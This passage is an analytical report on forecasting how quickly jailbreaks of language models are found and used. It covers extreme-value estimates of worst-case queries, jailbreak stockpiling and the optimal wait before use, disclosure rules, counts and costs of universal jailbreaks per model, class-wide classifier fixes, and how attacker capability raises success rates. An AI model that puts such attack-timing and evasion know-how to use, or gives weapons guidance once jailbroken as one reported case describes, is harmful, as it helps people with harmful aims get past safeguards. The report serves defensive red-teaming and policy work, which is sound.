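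The "largely constant" curves are based on only six successes for Llama and four for Qwen, too few to show how the hazard changes. The automatic judge disagreed with human labels in 17 per cent of 749 test cases, so one or two of those successes could easily be errors. The difference between Phi-3 Mini and the other two models is large enough to trust, but Topol found no significant overall difference between Llama and Qwen.

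### The worst of many queries

SABER and Topol both count repeated attempts on the same request. After a launch, users also send many different queries, and a developer may want to know how effective the worst of them will be. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate the worst query's effectiveness with extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics engineers use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from shorter records.

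They start by measuring each query's elicitation probability, p, which is the chance that one answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Even a query that the model nearly always refuses has a p slightly above zero, so a sample without a single harmful answer still contains information. They convert each p to a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

For many distributions, the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above ψ is nearly linear in ψ when ψ is high. Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten highest scores in the sample and extend it to the score that only one query in n should exceed. They then convert that score back to a probability, Q(n). Because the line is straight, −ln Q(n) falls as a power of n.

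For example, suppose that in a sample of 1,000 queries, one in 100 has a p above one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a p above one in 10,000. At these two thresholds, −ln p is 13.8 and 9.2, so it shrinks by a third with each tenfold increase in n. Two more tenfold increases reduce it to 6.1 and then 4.1. The worst query in 100,000 should therefore have a p of about 1.7 per cent, more than a hundred times the highest in the sample.

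In the main test, an AI model generated 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Jones and colleagues used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the probability of a harmful answer to the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 others, for two Claude models and their versions before safety training. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72 per cent of the time. It was too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

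The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. Since 72 per cent of the forecasts missed by less than a factor of ten, the others must have missed by more than a factor of 1,000 on average. Such errors are less alarming because most of the probabilities were tiny. But a line fitted to ten points depends heavily on which queries are in the sample.

To save time, the main test also used a proxy, the probability that the model would produce one particular harmful sentence. A smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku sampled real answers and checked them for a key term. Its forecasts were off by an average factor of only about 1.5, and in three cases out of four they correctly predicted whether the worst query's p would pass 50 per cent.

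Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, found a way to measure p from fewer real answers. They alter a copy of the model so that it gives harmful answers more often, sample from the copy, and weight each harmful answer by how likely the original model was to produce it compared with the copy. A harmful answer that is 1,000 times as likely from the copy counts as a thousandth of a success. The method can estimate a p of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples, whereas 500 samples from the original model would contain no harmful answer about 95 per cent of the time. It needs access to the model's internal weights, so outsiders cannot use it on closed models.

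In their measurements, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6 per cent of 313 harmful requests when asked each one once without a jailbreak. After 10,000 tries per request, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent of them. For Microsoft's Phi-4, the share rose from 1 to 27 per cent. The most effective of 25 ordinary rewordings also raised one request's p on Llama-3.1-8B from about one in eight million to 28 per cent.

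Angell and colleagues then used 30 per cent of the reworded requests to predict the worst p among the other 70 per cent, and the forecasts matched well. This was an easy test, because the random split put rewordings of the same request in both groups and the second group was little more than twice the size of the first. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) describes changing the model instead of the forecasting method, by fine-tuning it so that a small set of tasks gives a more accurate forecast of its worst case in a larger set.

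### A fixed attack on a fixed model

All of these forecasts assume that the attack and the model stay the same. Feng and colleagues fit α separately for each attack, model and judge, and warn that α may change if the requests change. Jones and colleagues drew the sample and the later queries from the same generator. They note that real adversaries may adapt to the model, a case their test did not cover. Topol repeated identical prompts.

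In the SABER study, Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts with ADV-LLM to predict that 74.3 per cent of requests to GPT-4.1-mini would be jailbroken within 1,000 attempts, and they were right to within a point. Jailbreak-R1 broke 99.97 per cent of the same requests on the same model. A developer who had tested only with ADV-LLM would have underestimated the success rate of an attacker using Jailbreak-R1 by about 26 points, and running more ADV-LLM attempts would not have revealed the error.

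These methods therefore forecast how successful known techniques will be with more use, but they don't predict when someone will find a new one. They also need a new sample whenever the developer changes the model or its classifiers.

They suit a jailbreak that somebody has already reported. After patching the classifier against Amazon's technique, for example, Anthropic could have tried each of several hundred requests 100 times and published the estimated share of requests that would get through within 1,000 tries. That would have been more informative than a block rate of over 99 per cent, which is compatible with any of the curves above that start at 1 per cent or less.

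## Zero-day stockpiles and jailbreaks held back

A discovery curve includes only the flaws that people report, and a forecast like SABER's can start only once testers have a technique to sample. Governments and criminals keep some software flaws secret for their own use, and a skilled attacker could do the same with a jailbreak.

### A private stock of 207 exploits

A zero-day is a vulnerability with no public fix, usually because the software's maker doesn't know about it. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a vulnerability. Outsiders rarely see collections of zero-days or exploits, but Ablon and Bogart (2017), in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, studied one for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. It came from a group they call BUSBY to protect its identity. Some of BUSBY's researchers had worked for governments, and governments use many of its products. The data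 cover 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016, excluding 20 to 30 that were too sensitive to share.

Three analysts searched public databases, mailing lists and the wider web for each flaw, spending 30 to 45 minutes on each.

| What had happened to the flaw by March 2016 | Exploits |
|---|---|
| Still secret, in software the vendor maintains | 66 |
| Still secret, in software the vendor has abandoned | 13 |
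| Somebody else found it and made it public | 75 |
| BUSBY made it public | 8 |
| The vendor removed it by chance while rewriting code | 21 |
| Uncertain | 24 |

The 21 flaws that vendors removed by chance never entered any public count, although BUSBY had found them. Exploit developers told Ablon and Bogart that most of their exploits stop working this way, but in BUSBY's data outside discovery was more than three times as common as chance removal.

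Ablon and Bogart estimated how long a flaw stays secret from the 127 exploits that had a recorded start date and were either still secret or public because of an outsider. The median was 5.07 years, with a 95 per cent interval of 3.71 to 7.55. A quarter became public within about a year and a half, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. The average was 6.9 years, but this assumes a constant hazard, because many of the flaws were still secret when the study ended. The type of flaw, the platform and the availability of source code made no significant difference to how long a flaw stayed secret, but the sample was too small to detect a modest effect.

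Ablon and Bogart also calculated the share of a stockpile that outsiders expose in a given period, assuming the owner discards the exposed flaws after each period. The median was 5.76 per cent for a year and 0.87 per cent for 90 days. Over all 14 years, about 40 per cent of the exploits became public, or 36 per cent excluding the eight that BUSBY itself disclosed.

The yearly figure of 5.76 per cent is hard to reconcile with the median lifetime. If half of the flaws become public within 5.07 years, about 13 per cent should do so each year. One likely reason for the gap is that the yearly calculation also counts exploits whose fate was uncertain or whose code had changed, which the survival analysis left out. Another is that the share varied widely from year to year, with a standard deviation of 6.79 points, so the median may be well below the mean. The 5.76 per cent figure therefore probably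 understates the yearly rediscovery rate and makes stockpiles look safer than they are.

Both figures count only rediscoveries that became public. Ablon and Bogart could not compare BUSBY's stock with a rival's, and they note that a second finder might also keep quiet because they work for an agency that wants to use the flaw, are saving it for a hacking contest with a large prize, or find the vendor difficult to deal with. The true rate is therefore higher by an unknown amount. It has probably also risen since 2016 because of the surge in AI-assisted searching.

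### Why a large search can miss the attacker's flaw

A defender can be very unlikely to find the same flaw as an attacker, even with far more testing time. In *Why Information Security is Hard*, Anderson imagines a product with 1,000,000 flaws, each of which takes an average of 1,000,000,000 hours of testing to find. Paddy, who works for the Irish Republican Army, wants to break into a British Army computer and can spend 1,000 hours a year on testing. Brian, whose job is to stop him, has 10,000,000 hours a year.

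With a million flaws to stumble on, any tester finds one about every 1,000 hours, so Paddy finds one a year. The chance that Brian finds one particular flaw in T hours, if it takes M hours on average, is

1 − e^(−T/M)

For Brian's first year, T/M is 0.01, so he finds about 1 per cent of the flaws, or 10,000, and has about a 1 per cent chance of having found Paddy's. (Anderson's paper gives 100,000 flaws and 10 per cent, which would need ten times as many hours.) After ten years, Paddy has about ten flaws, and Brian has found one of them on average.

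Anderson's later paper *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* assumes the same flaws and a defender who spends a million hours looking for them. That defender finds about 1,000 flaws and has a 0.1 per cent chance of finding the attacker's.

The result depends on every flaw being equally hard to find. In the earlier example of 20 easy and 20 hard flaws, an attacker's first find is an easy one 99 times out of 100. A defender who has searched for 1,000 hours has almost certainly found that flaw too, even after finding only 22 of the 40. BUSBY's flaws fall between these cases. Outsiders exposed perhaps 6 to 13 per cent of them a year, far more than Brian's 1 per cent, but a holder could still plan on years of use.

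Anderson considers three things that might help the defender. The first is that only 1 per cent of the flaws may matter for security, but Paddy would then need 100 helpers, which is still far less effort than Brian's. The second is making the security-critical part of the program small enough to search thoroughly, which Anderson thinks commercial pressure makes unlikely. The third is a fix that removes a whole class of flaws at once, such as a new compiler. Retraining a safety classifier might similarly block many jailbreaks at once, including ones that an attacker has kept secret.

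### When an attacker should save a jailbreak

A secret software flaw is worth keeping because it gives access to a particular target. Attackers have a further reason to save a secret jailbreak, since the next model may be able to do more for whoever gets past its safeguards. *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)*, a 2026 essay, describes this with a toy model in which an attacker has one jailbreak and chooses how many months, Δ, to wait before using it.

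The jailbreak may stop working in the meantime, because the developer improves its classifiers, because someone else reports the technique, or because it fails on newer models. If its half-life is h months, the chance that it still works after Δ months is 2^(−Δ/h). Meanwhile, the models improve. If their capability doubles every τ months, the model assumes that each doubling adds one more unit of value, so a working jailbreak is worth 1 + Δ/τ times as much after the wait. The expected value of waiting is the product:

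U(Δ) = 2^(−Δ/h)·(1 + Δ/τ)

To find the best wait, differentiate with respect to Δ:

dU/dΔ = 2^(−Δ/h)·[1/τ − (ln 2/h)·(1 + Δ/τ)]

The expression in square brackets is zero when 1 + Δ/τ = h/(τ·ln 2), which gives

best wait = h/ln 2 − τ

or zero if that is negative. For τ, the essay uses 4.3 months, the doubling time for the length of task that AI systems can complete, as measured by the research organisation METR. An attacker should then wait only if the jailbreak's half-life is longer than about three months.

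| Half-life | Best wait | Chance it still works by then | Expected value, compared with using it now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | None | 100% | 1.0 times |
| 6 months | 4.4 months | 60% | 1.2 times |
| 12 months | 13 months | 47% | 1.9 times |
| 61 months, as for BUSBY's flaws | 84 months | 39% | 7.9 times |

If a jailbreak has a half-life of six months, an attacker who waits accepts a 40 per cent chance of losing everything for an average gain of about a fifth. Anyone who needs money soon, or dislikes risk, would use the jailbreak at once. The case for waiting is strong only when the half-life is a year or more.

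Nobody has published a half-life for secret jailbreaks. 0DIN's falling counts suggest that known jailbreaks don't last long, but a secret one might last longer because developers cannot train against it directly. Jailbreaks probably last far less than the five-year median for zero-days, because developers replace models and retrain classifiers much more often than software companies rewrite their products.

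How long an attacker should wait also depends heavily on how the value of misuse grows. If that value doubled each time capability doubled, instead of rising by one unit, an attacker whose jailbreak had a half-life of six months should wait indefinitely, while one whose jailbreak had a half-life of four months should not wait at all. The essay acknowledges that misuse value could grow faster than it assumes, or could level off.

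The argument also depends heavily on two assumptions, that attackers plan ahead and that defenders strengthen their safeguards when they discover an attack. The essay acknowledges that the second may be false for some models. If using a jailbreak did not increase the risk of losing it, an attacker could use it now and again later, and would gain nothing by holding it back.

The evidence for strategic waiting is thin. According to the essay, it is reasonably likely that some well-funded groups are stockpiling jailbreaks, but it gives no observed case. BUSBY shows that skilled people hold back software flaws for years, and one exploit development group told Ablon and Bogart that about half of its finished exploits go unused. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, cite reports that Russian cybercriminals have already used jailbreaks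 and that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in them. These attackers are not waiting, although any who do wait would be much harder to notice.

The essay suggests that many capable attackers have also not started looking for jailbreaks, because today's models are too weak to be useful to them. Bounty hunters make the same calculation, searching more when the payoff is larger. The launch of a very capable model could therefore bring new searchers as well as jailbreaks that people had saved for it, and both would make the start of its curve steeper than its predecessor's.

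### What keeps reports out of the public record

Many people who find jailbreaks want to report them. Rich Barton-Cooper has found universal jailbreaks in several families of models, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, so both have an interest in easier reporting. They describe the rules as they stood in August 2026.

Only OpenAI and Anthropic offered definite routes for reporting jailbreaks. For weapons-related jailbreaks, these routes were the companies' bounty programs, which have broad secrecy agreements. Participants in Anthropic's program need the company's consent to disclose a jailbreak, even one it has already fixed. OpenAI's agreement covers every prompt, answer and finding. It is unclear whether a participant may warn a second company whose model has the same weakness.

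Other companies, including Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, excluded jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Google directs users to feedback buttons in its products, but when Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried them, they found no way to describe a technique and got no acknowledgement. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak, with evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automatic reply. Few independent researchers can telephone government officials, as Amazon could about Fable 5, and they may break a developer's terms of use just by testing its model.

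Developers also grade the reports themselves, often by criteria they don't publish. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that this tempts developers to rate findings too low, because a confirmed universal jailbreak embarrasses a company that has advertised its safeguards. They also cite legal scholars who warned that a written record of a model's risks could help a plaintiff prove that the developer was negligent. That gives a company a reason to leave a report unanswered, though Barton-Cooper and Gleave don't show that any company has done so for that reason.

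Anderson writes that his team often saw software vendors, too, keep quiet about flaws and release fixes only when publicity forced them to, partly because a fix undermined earlier claims of absolute protection. One vendor spent an entire nine-month grace period arguing internally about which department was to blame.

Developers have good reasons for some secrecy. Publishing a working jailbreak before a fix is ready would give it to attackers, and a report may contain weapons instructions that should stay private indefinitely. Google gives a different reason for leaving jailbreaks out of its programme, saying that fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute this because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. A jailbreak may still work on other companies' models after one company fixes it. This is a reason to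 keep the details from the public for longer, but also the best argument for telling the other companies.

Anthropic's programme for hacking-related jailbreaks of Fable 5 has looser rules. Anyone can submit a finding without a secrecy agreement, publish it after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, and report it to other affected companies. The programme doesn't pay for reports.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to adopt similar terms and publish their grading criteria. They also propose an independent clearing house that would accept reports all year, grade them by one standard, and notify every affected company and the relevant governments at the same time. Finders could publish after a limited period, and companies would jointly fund rewards. The proposal is modelled on the CERT Coordination Center, which has played this role for software flaws since 1988. In July 2026, researchers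 from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws to that centre. Its success depends on whether the companies take part.

The proposed clearing house would help forecasting most by publishing how many jailbreaks people report for each model, how severe they are and how long each takes to fix. Its data would still leave out any jailbreaks that attackers kept secret.

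### Half of the finds, six months late

Suppose people find ten jailbreaks a month in a new model, publishing half of them immediately and the other half six months later. The table compares a search that continues at this pace with one that stops after month 6.

| Month | Found, search continues | Public, search continues | Found, search stops | Public, search stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30 | 15 | 30 | 15 |
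| 6 | 60 | 30 | 60 | 30 |
| 9 | 90 | 60 | 60 | 45 |
| 12 | 120 | 90 | 60 | 60 |

For the first six months, the public curves are identical and show half of the true total. If the search continues, the public rate then doubles from five a month to ten, although people are finding jailbreaks no faster than before. In a logistic fit, this would look like growing attention. If the search stops, the public curve keeps rising at five a month for another six months. A straight line through the first six months would then predict the public total at month 12 exactly, even though nobody had found anything since month 6.

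If the delay is known, it is easy to correct for. Let F(t) be the number found by month t and P(t) the number made public. Then P(t) = ½F(t) + ½F(t − 6), which rearranges to

F(t) = 2P(t) − F(t − 6)

At month 9 of the continuing search, this gives 2 × 60 − 30 = 90, the true total. Using the formula requires the share of late reports and the length of the delay, and developers publish neither.

The curve's shape is distorted less if a constant share of jailbreaks never becomes public. If a tenth stay secret forever, every point on the curve is a tenth too low, but the date of the peak is unchanged. In practice, the share probably varies between jailbreaks. Anyone can post a mild one on social media the day they find it, while secrecy agreements cover the universal, weapons-related ones, which a patient attacker also has most reason to save. The public record is therefore likely to be least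 complete for the jailbreaks that matter most.

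## Which software assumptions hold for jailbreaks

No published study appears to have fitted a vulnerability discovery model to the dates when people found jailbreaks after a launch. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) makes the closest proposal, though it concerns ordinary mistakes. It suggests that, within one field of use, the number of distinct recurring failures known for a language model grows only with the logarithm of the number of failures examined. The paper offers this as an assumption and describes the obvious test, counting distinct failures in larger and larger samples, as missing. Brady and colleagues' argument gives the running total of software flaws the same logarithmic growth.

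The case for using software formulas therefore rests on whether their assumptions hold for jailbreaks.

| Assumption behind the formulas | In software | For jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| People can count distinct flaws | Roughly, though databases disagree | Barely, because a few techniques combine into millions of variants |
| Each fix removes one flaw from a fixed pool | Mostly | No, one fix can block a whole class, and new techniques keep arriving |
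| The product stays the same while people search it | Often for a year or more | For weeks or a few months |
| The searchers' skill stays the same | Less and less, since AI tools arrived | No |
| Attention grows with use and falls when a successor arrives | Yes | Probably, but much faster |

### One flaw or hundreds

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind FAR.AI's leaderboard, shows how hard jailbreaks are to count. The team collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from public papers, code repositories and forums. A jailbreak usually combines several of these, and there are more than 100 million valid combinations. The team tested 1,000 random combinations, and another 500 that an experienced red-teamer put together, against the newest models from four companies.

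They tested each combination separately on five subjects, such as chemical weapons and hacking. In each subject, a combination first had to succeed on four of eight harmful requests, then half of another 24, and finally three quarters of the full set of 72. A combination that passed all three stages in at least one subject counted as a universal jailbreak.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | In 500 expert combinations |
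|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

The totals depend on how many combinations the team chose to run. If the random sample is representative, 6.3 per cent of all combinations work on Grok 4.5, so it has more than six million universal jailbreaks. By comparison, Windows XP had 728 known vulnerabilities more than a decade after its release. A ceiling of six million would be useless in a logistic formula, because people could search for years without noticeably reducing the number left.

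Most of these jailbreaks probably exploit a few weaknesses. Across the two vulnerable models and five subjects, the expert's combinations did best where the random ones did best, with a correlation of 0.93. Timm and colleagues conclude that the expert exploited the same weak points better and did not find new ones. That is plausible, but the expert used the same 67 building blocks and so had little chance of finding a very different weakness.

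For their cost estimates, they discount near-duplicates. The similarity of two jailbreaks is the number of building blocks they share divided by the number that appear in either, ignoring any block that every candidate contains. If n jailbreaks carry equal weight and every pair has similarity s, their formula for the effective number of jailbreaks reduces to

n / [1 + (n − 1)·s]

If s is 0.2, 63 jailbreaks count as 4.7 and 385 count as 4.9. The effective number cannot exceed 1/s, here 5, however many more variants the team finds. It is a far better quantity to forecast than the raw count, but it only accounts for shared building blocks. Two jailbreaks with no building block in common might still get through the same gap in a classifier.

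The cost of finding a jailbreak also depends on these choices. FAR.AI announced a cost of $24 for finding a universal hacking jailbreak for Grok 4.5. Timm and colleagues get $206 when they discount near-duplicates and include the cost of confirming that a jailbreak works reliably. The figure rises to $954 for an attacker who runs the full confirmation test on every candidate without screening first. The models rank the same under all of these methods, so the data are good enough to compare models even though nobody knows how many jailbreaks each one has.

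Software researchers had a milder version of this problem, since one Firefox flaw could appear as one entry or three. Nguyen and Massacci could at least count Mozilla's advisories, which roughly correspond to fixes. A similar approach might work for jailbreaks, treating all variants that a single fix would block as one jailbreak, but only the developer could count this way, and only after making the fix.

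### Fixes that block a whole class

In the logistic formula, each discovery lowers the number of remaining flaws, B − Ω, by one, but a good fix for a jailbreak can lower it by much more. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested whether a defence could learn to block a type of jailbreak from a single example. They used six published attack strategies against three models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o. For each strategy, they took one successful jailbreak, had a language model write about 1,000 similar ones, and retrained a classifier that screens requests.

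The attack success rate fell by a factor of more than 240 for the same strategies and more than 15 for variants that the classifier had not seen. Without the machine-written examples, the retrained classifier let through 12 per cent of attacks on average, compared with about 1.3 per cent with them. The classifier refused only slightly more harmless requests than before.

Suppose a product has 600 flaws in six families of 100. If these are software flaws and the vendor patches the 60 that people find, 540 remain. If they are jailbreaks, people might find one from each family, and each fix might block 93.6 per cent of its family, the average reduction that Peng and colleagues measured on unseen variants. About 38 would then remain after only six discoveries. A formula that expects each find to remove one flaw would predict many more reports than would arrive.

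The experiment was easier for the defender than a real launch would be. Peng and colleagues specified the unseen variants themselves, and they warn that attackers who know how the defence learns may be able to design attacks around it. A developer also has to notice a jailbreak before it can respond. Peng and colleagues add that a quick response is not enough where a single harmful answer could cause great damage.

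Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but how long the fix lasts depends on how broad it is. Timm and colleagues expected word-for-word copies of public jailbreaks to do badly because developers patch the ones that circulate widely, so they rebuilt each technique in a new form. Many of these versions worked, so a fix that recognises only the published wording leaves the weakness in place.

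Even a broad defence gets worse if nobody maintains it. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) collected 3,900 jailbreak attempts and 19,650 harmless requests dated from February to December 2023. A detector trained only on the first month missed 0.2 per cent of jailbreaks at first and 5.5 per cent nine months later, because people had switched to jailbreaks that looked different. Retraining the detector every week on its own past judgements, with no new human labels, reduced the share it missed from 4 per cent to 0.3 per cent when it was set to wrongly flag one harmless request in 1,000.

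The decline happened even though Piet and colleagues assumed that attackers were not trying to evade this detector. If attackers were trying, its performance would presumably decline faster. The weekly retraining also works only while jailbreaks change gradually, because a detector that fails to recognise a new kind of attack will label it harmless and then be trained on that wrong label.

The pool of jailbreaks shrinks suddenly when a developer makes a broad fix, and grows again as people invent techniques that the fix doesn't cover. The formulas don't account for either change. Software fixes can fail too. *Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes* (2025) examines security fixes in the Linux kernel that needed a later correction. Developers discovered most of the faulty fixes within 50 to 200 days, but one spelling mistake in a fix went unnoticed for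 more than four years. These failures are exceptions, because a software fix normally removes the flaw permanently, whereas jailbreaks don't follow that rule at all.

Fast patching also means that a test before launch should measure how much help an attacker gets before each fix, which matters more than the number of jailbreaks found. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) shows how a developer might argue that its safeguards are good enough. It points out that a red-teamer with one universal jailbreak can run through a whole list of prepared requests before anyone patches it. A real attacker has to stop and act on the answers, so a patch may arrive after only a few requests. The example developer therefore patches during the test, every 24 hours or as soon as a red-teamer has had as many answers as a user could benefit from in a day.

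One software pattern that does seem to hold for jailbreaks is that a given searcher finds the easy flaws first. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), an automated attacker revised its attempts step by step. Of its 477 successes against Fable 5, 247 came at the first step, as did 364 of its 670 against Fable 5.1. By the third step, there were few new successes. But this shows one attacking program running out of new approaches to each request. As Brady and colleagues argued about software testers, someone with different ideas could start finding more flaws.

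### Too short a life for a curve

Nguyen and Massacci needed six months of data before fitting their first curve to a browser, and the S-shaped formulas took about 18 months to give passable forecasts six months ahead. Few leading language models stay current that long. Timm and colleagues began testing the newest model from each of four companies in the week of 29 June 2026, and by the week of 13 July newer models had replaced three of the four.

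Fable 5's record is even more broken up, with a suspension three days after launch, a new classifier on 1 July and a successor in September. Even if Anthropic made no other changes to the classifiers that summer, Fable 5 was never the company's newest public model, with the same safeguards, for as long as three months.

Fitting a curve depends on the number of jailbreaks found, not the number of months. A popular language model could receive more reports in a week than Firefox 3.0 did in half a year, so a developer might have enough data on mild jailbreaks within a few weeks. But a model could be out of date before anyone finds two or three universal jailbreaks.

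Researchers could get around this by carrying information over from one model to the next, as Kim and Singh did with shared code. Browser versions share a measurable amount of code, so they plausibly share flaws. Outsiders have no equivalent measure for AI models, and a new version can be more or less resistant to jailbreaks than the last. *aiXamine* (2026), a set of automated safety tests, scores each model out of 100 on resistance to three kinds of jailbreak.

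| Developer | Successive models and scores |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o: 51, GPT-5: 90 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5: 71, Claude 4.5: 98 |
| xAI | Grok 3: 47, Grok 4: 73, Grok 4.1: 78 |

All of these scores rise, but Franco's tests found that Fable 5.1 gave harmful answers more often than Fable 5. Timm and colleagues found both kinds of change in a single update. Ten of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks for biological weapons on Grok 4.3, but none were on Grok 4.5. In the other four subjects, the newer model had about as many universal jailbreaks or more. A curve for Grok 4.3 would therefore have overestimated jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 for biological weapons and underestimated them for some other subjects.

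Running the same set of attacks on every new release avoids the problem of models' short lives, but it gives one data point per model instead of a curve. It also measures how well the new model resists old techniques, not how quickly people will find new ones.

### Attackers that keep improving

Most software formulas assume a steady search effort. None includes a measure of searchers' skill, which has become a problem for software as well. *SoK* (2026), a review of how well AI systems find and fix software flaws, traced how quickly these skills spread. Models with publicly downloadable weights matched the first system to find and confirm flaws competently after about ten months, and matched it at expert level after about a year. One such model was indistinguishable from a restricted one only four months later.

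People can also use such models to attack other models. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) measured how much the attacker's ability matters. The researchers removed the safety training from 22 models so that they would agree to attack, and ran them against 29 target models, in more than 600 pairs. Each attacker tried four published methods on 50 harmful requests, with up to 25 attempts per request, and the researchers kept the best method's success rate for each pair.

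They used scores on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam, as a measure of general ability. The capability gap, δ, is the difference between the attacker's and the target's scores after a transformation that stretches the scale near 0 and 100 per cent:

δ = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score), where logit(p) = ln[p/(1 − p)]

For a fixed target, the success rate follows a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, in δ. The typical curve across the targets is

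logit(success rate) = 1.73·δ − 0.79

Against a target that scores 50 per cent on the exam, and so has a logit of zero, an attacker that scores 35 per cent has a δ of −0.62 and succeeds on about 13 per cent of requests. An attacker that scores 50 per cent succeeds on 31 per cent, and one that scores 62 per cent, about the level of the strongest attacker in the study, succeeds on 51 per cent. The success rate of the strongest of these three attackers is about four times that of the weakest, although the target is the same.

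The horizontal axis of this S-curve is the attacker's ability relative to the target's, so the curve is unrelated to the one in the logistic discovery model. It rises as attackers improve, even if nobody learns anything about the target. An old model could therefore get easier to break each year even if no more people try. Panfilov and colleagues recommend retesting deployed systems whenever somebody releases a much stronger open model.

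The formula also implies that people will become less effective at jailbreaking as models improve. Panfilov and colleagues give a human red-teamer an assumed exam score of 89.8 per cent. On the typical curve, that person succeeds on 64 per cent of requests to a model that scores 80 per cent, but only 11 per cent of requests to one that scores 95 per cent. This forecast is doubtful because it treats human ability as fixed. As the researchers acknowledge, people learn from each success and reuse it. They can also use AI tools. Davies says his team at the UK institute has responded with more sophisticated attacks each time defenders have made progress.

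A target's own capability also explained only about 10 per cent of the variation in resistance in his data from human attackers. In Panfilov and colleagues' study, it explained 83 per cent, after they left out four early Llama models that were much harder to break than their exam scores predicted. Leaving out those models probably strengthened the relationship, as did the wide range of models tested, from a very small Llama to OpenAI's o3. The excluded models are the best evidence that safety training can outweigh ability. In *aiXamine*, a small Qwen3.5 model with 9 billion parameters scored 99, slightly above Claude 4.5.

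The most useful finding for forecasting is therefore the curve for a single target, which shows how fast its resistance falls as attackers improve. A developer could estimate this curve for its own model by testing it against a range of weaker and stronger attackers. The curve would describe success on individual requests. Panfilov and colleagues did not measure how long it takes to find a universal jailbreak, and most of their targets lacked the separate safety classifiers that now protect the strongest systems.

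### Attention after a launch

The assumption that attention drives discovery probably holds best for jailbreaks. Alhazmi and colleagues described users and vulnerability searchers moving to a new operating system and leaving when its successor arrived. Testers of language models do the same. 0DIN ran its catalogue against Fable 5 within hours of the launch, and Anthropic moved its bounty testers to Claude Opus 4 on the day of its release. FAR.AI ranks the newest model from each company and plans to update its leaderboard with each major release.

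Windows 95 took more than three years to reach its peak rate of vulnerability discovery. Jailbreak discovery has no comparable slow start, because the people who look for jailbreaks are already waiting when a model launches and many have techniques ready to try. It seems more likely to follow a burst and a long decline, as in the software bounties on HackerOne, than the logistic curve's slow rise and symmetrical fall.

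The logistic formula may be better suited to the spread of a known jailbreak than to the discovery of new ones. Its rate is proportional to Ω·(B − Ω), which makes sense if Ω is the number of people using a jailbreak and each of them may pass it on to one of the B − Ω who aren't yet. Piet and colleagues describe this kind of process, in which somebody discovers a jailbreak and many others then adopt it. Part of their data comes from a website where people posted jailbreaks and voted on whether they worked, and they used the votes to estimate how common each one was on a given day. Votes measure popularity, so they cannot date the discovery of new jailbreaks, but a developer could use a similar curve to judge how quickly it has to respond.

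Falling attention can also hide an increase in successful attacks. Suppose half of the people attacking a model leave when its successor arrives, while the rest replace an AI attacker that scores 35 per cent on the exam with one that scores 50. On the typical curve for a target that scores 50 per cent, the remaining attackers' success rate rises from 13 to 31 per cent, so total successes increase by about 16 per cent. If the people who left were the ones reporting jailbreaks, the curve of publicly reported jailbreaks would flatten even as successes increased.

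Attackers can also choose between models, whereas they often cannot choose which software to attack. Someone breaking into a bank has to find a flaw in the software the bank runs, but someone who wants help with a weapon can use any model that is capable enough. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* predicts that people refused by one model will try several others. FAR.AI estimated that finding a universal jailbreak cost $58 on average for Grok 4.5 and would cost more than $14,000 for Fable 5, if one exists. People with harmful aims may therefore focus on the capable model with the weakest safeguards, while researchers and bounty hunters focus on the newest. If few new jailbreaks of Fable 5 were found for several months, its safeguards could be holding, or attackers could have found what they needed elsewhere. The second explanation does not apply to hacking, where Fable 5's ability gave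 attackers a reason to keep trying.

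## Correcting a pre-release estimate, with numbers

A developer without enough data for a discovery curve can still make a forecast from its own test results. In a hypothetical example, testers spend 3,000 hours before launch looking for a universal jailbreak and find none. The developer expects the public to spend 30,000 hours trying in the first month, or about 1,000 hours a day.

### What 3,000 clean hours rule out

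Suppose the hazard is constant at h per hour. The chance of finding nothing in H hours of searching is e^(−hH), which falls to 5 per cent when hH is about 3. For H = 3,000, that gives an h of about 0.001, or one find per 1,000 hours. This is a 95 per cent upper bound on the hazard, because at any higher rate the testers would have had a more than 95 per cent chance of finding something.

Much lower hazards also fit the result, and some of them would still let the public find a jailbreak within a month.

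| Average hours per find | Chance that 3,000 hours of testing find nothing | Chance that 30,000 public hours find at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5% | nearly 100% |
| 10,000 | 74% | 95% |
| 100,000 | 97% | 26% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.7% | 3% |

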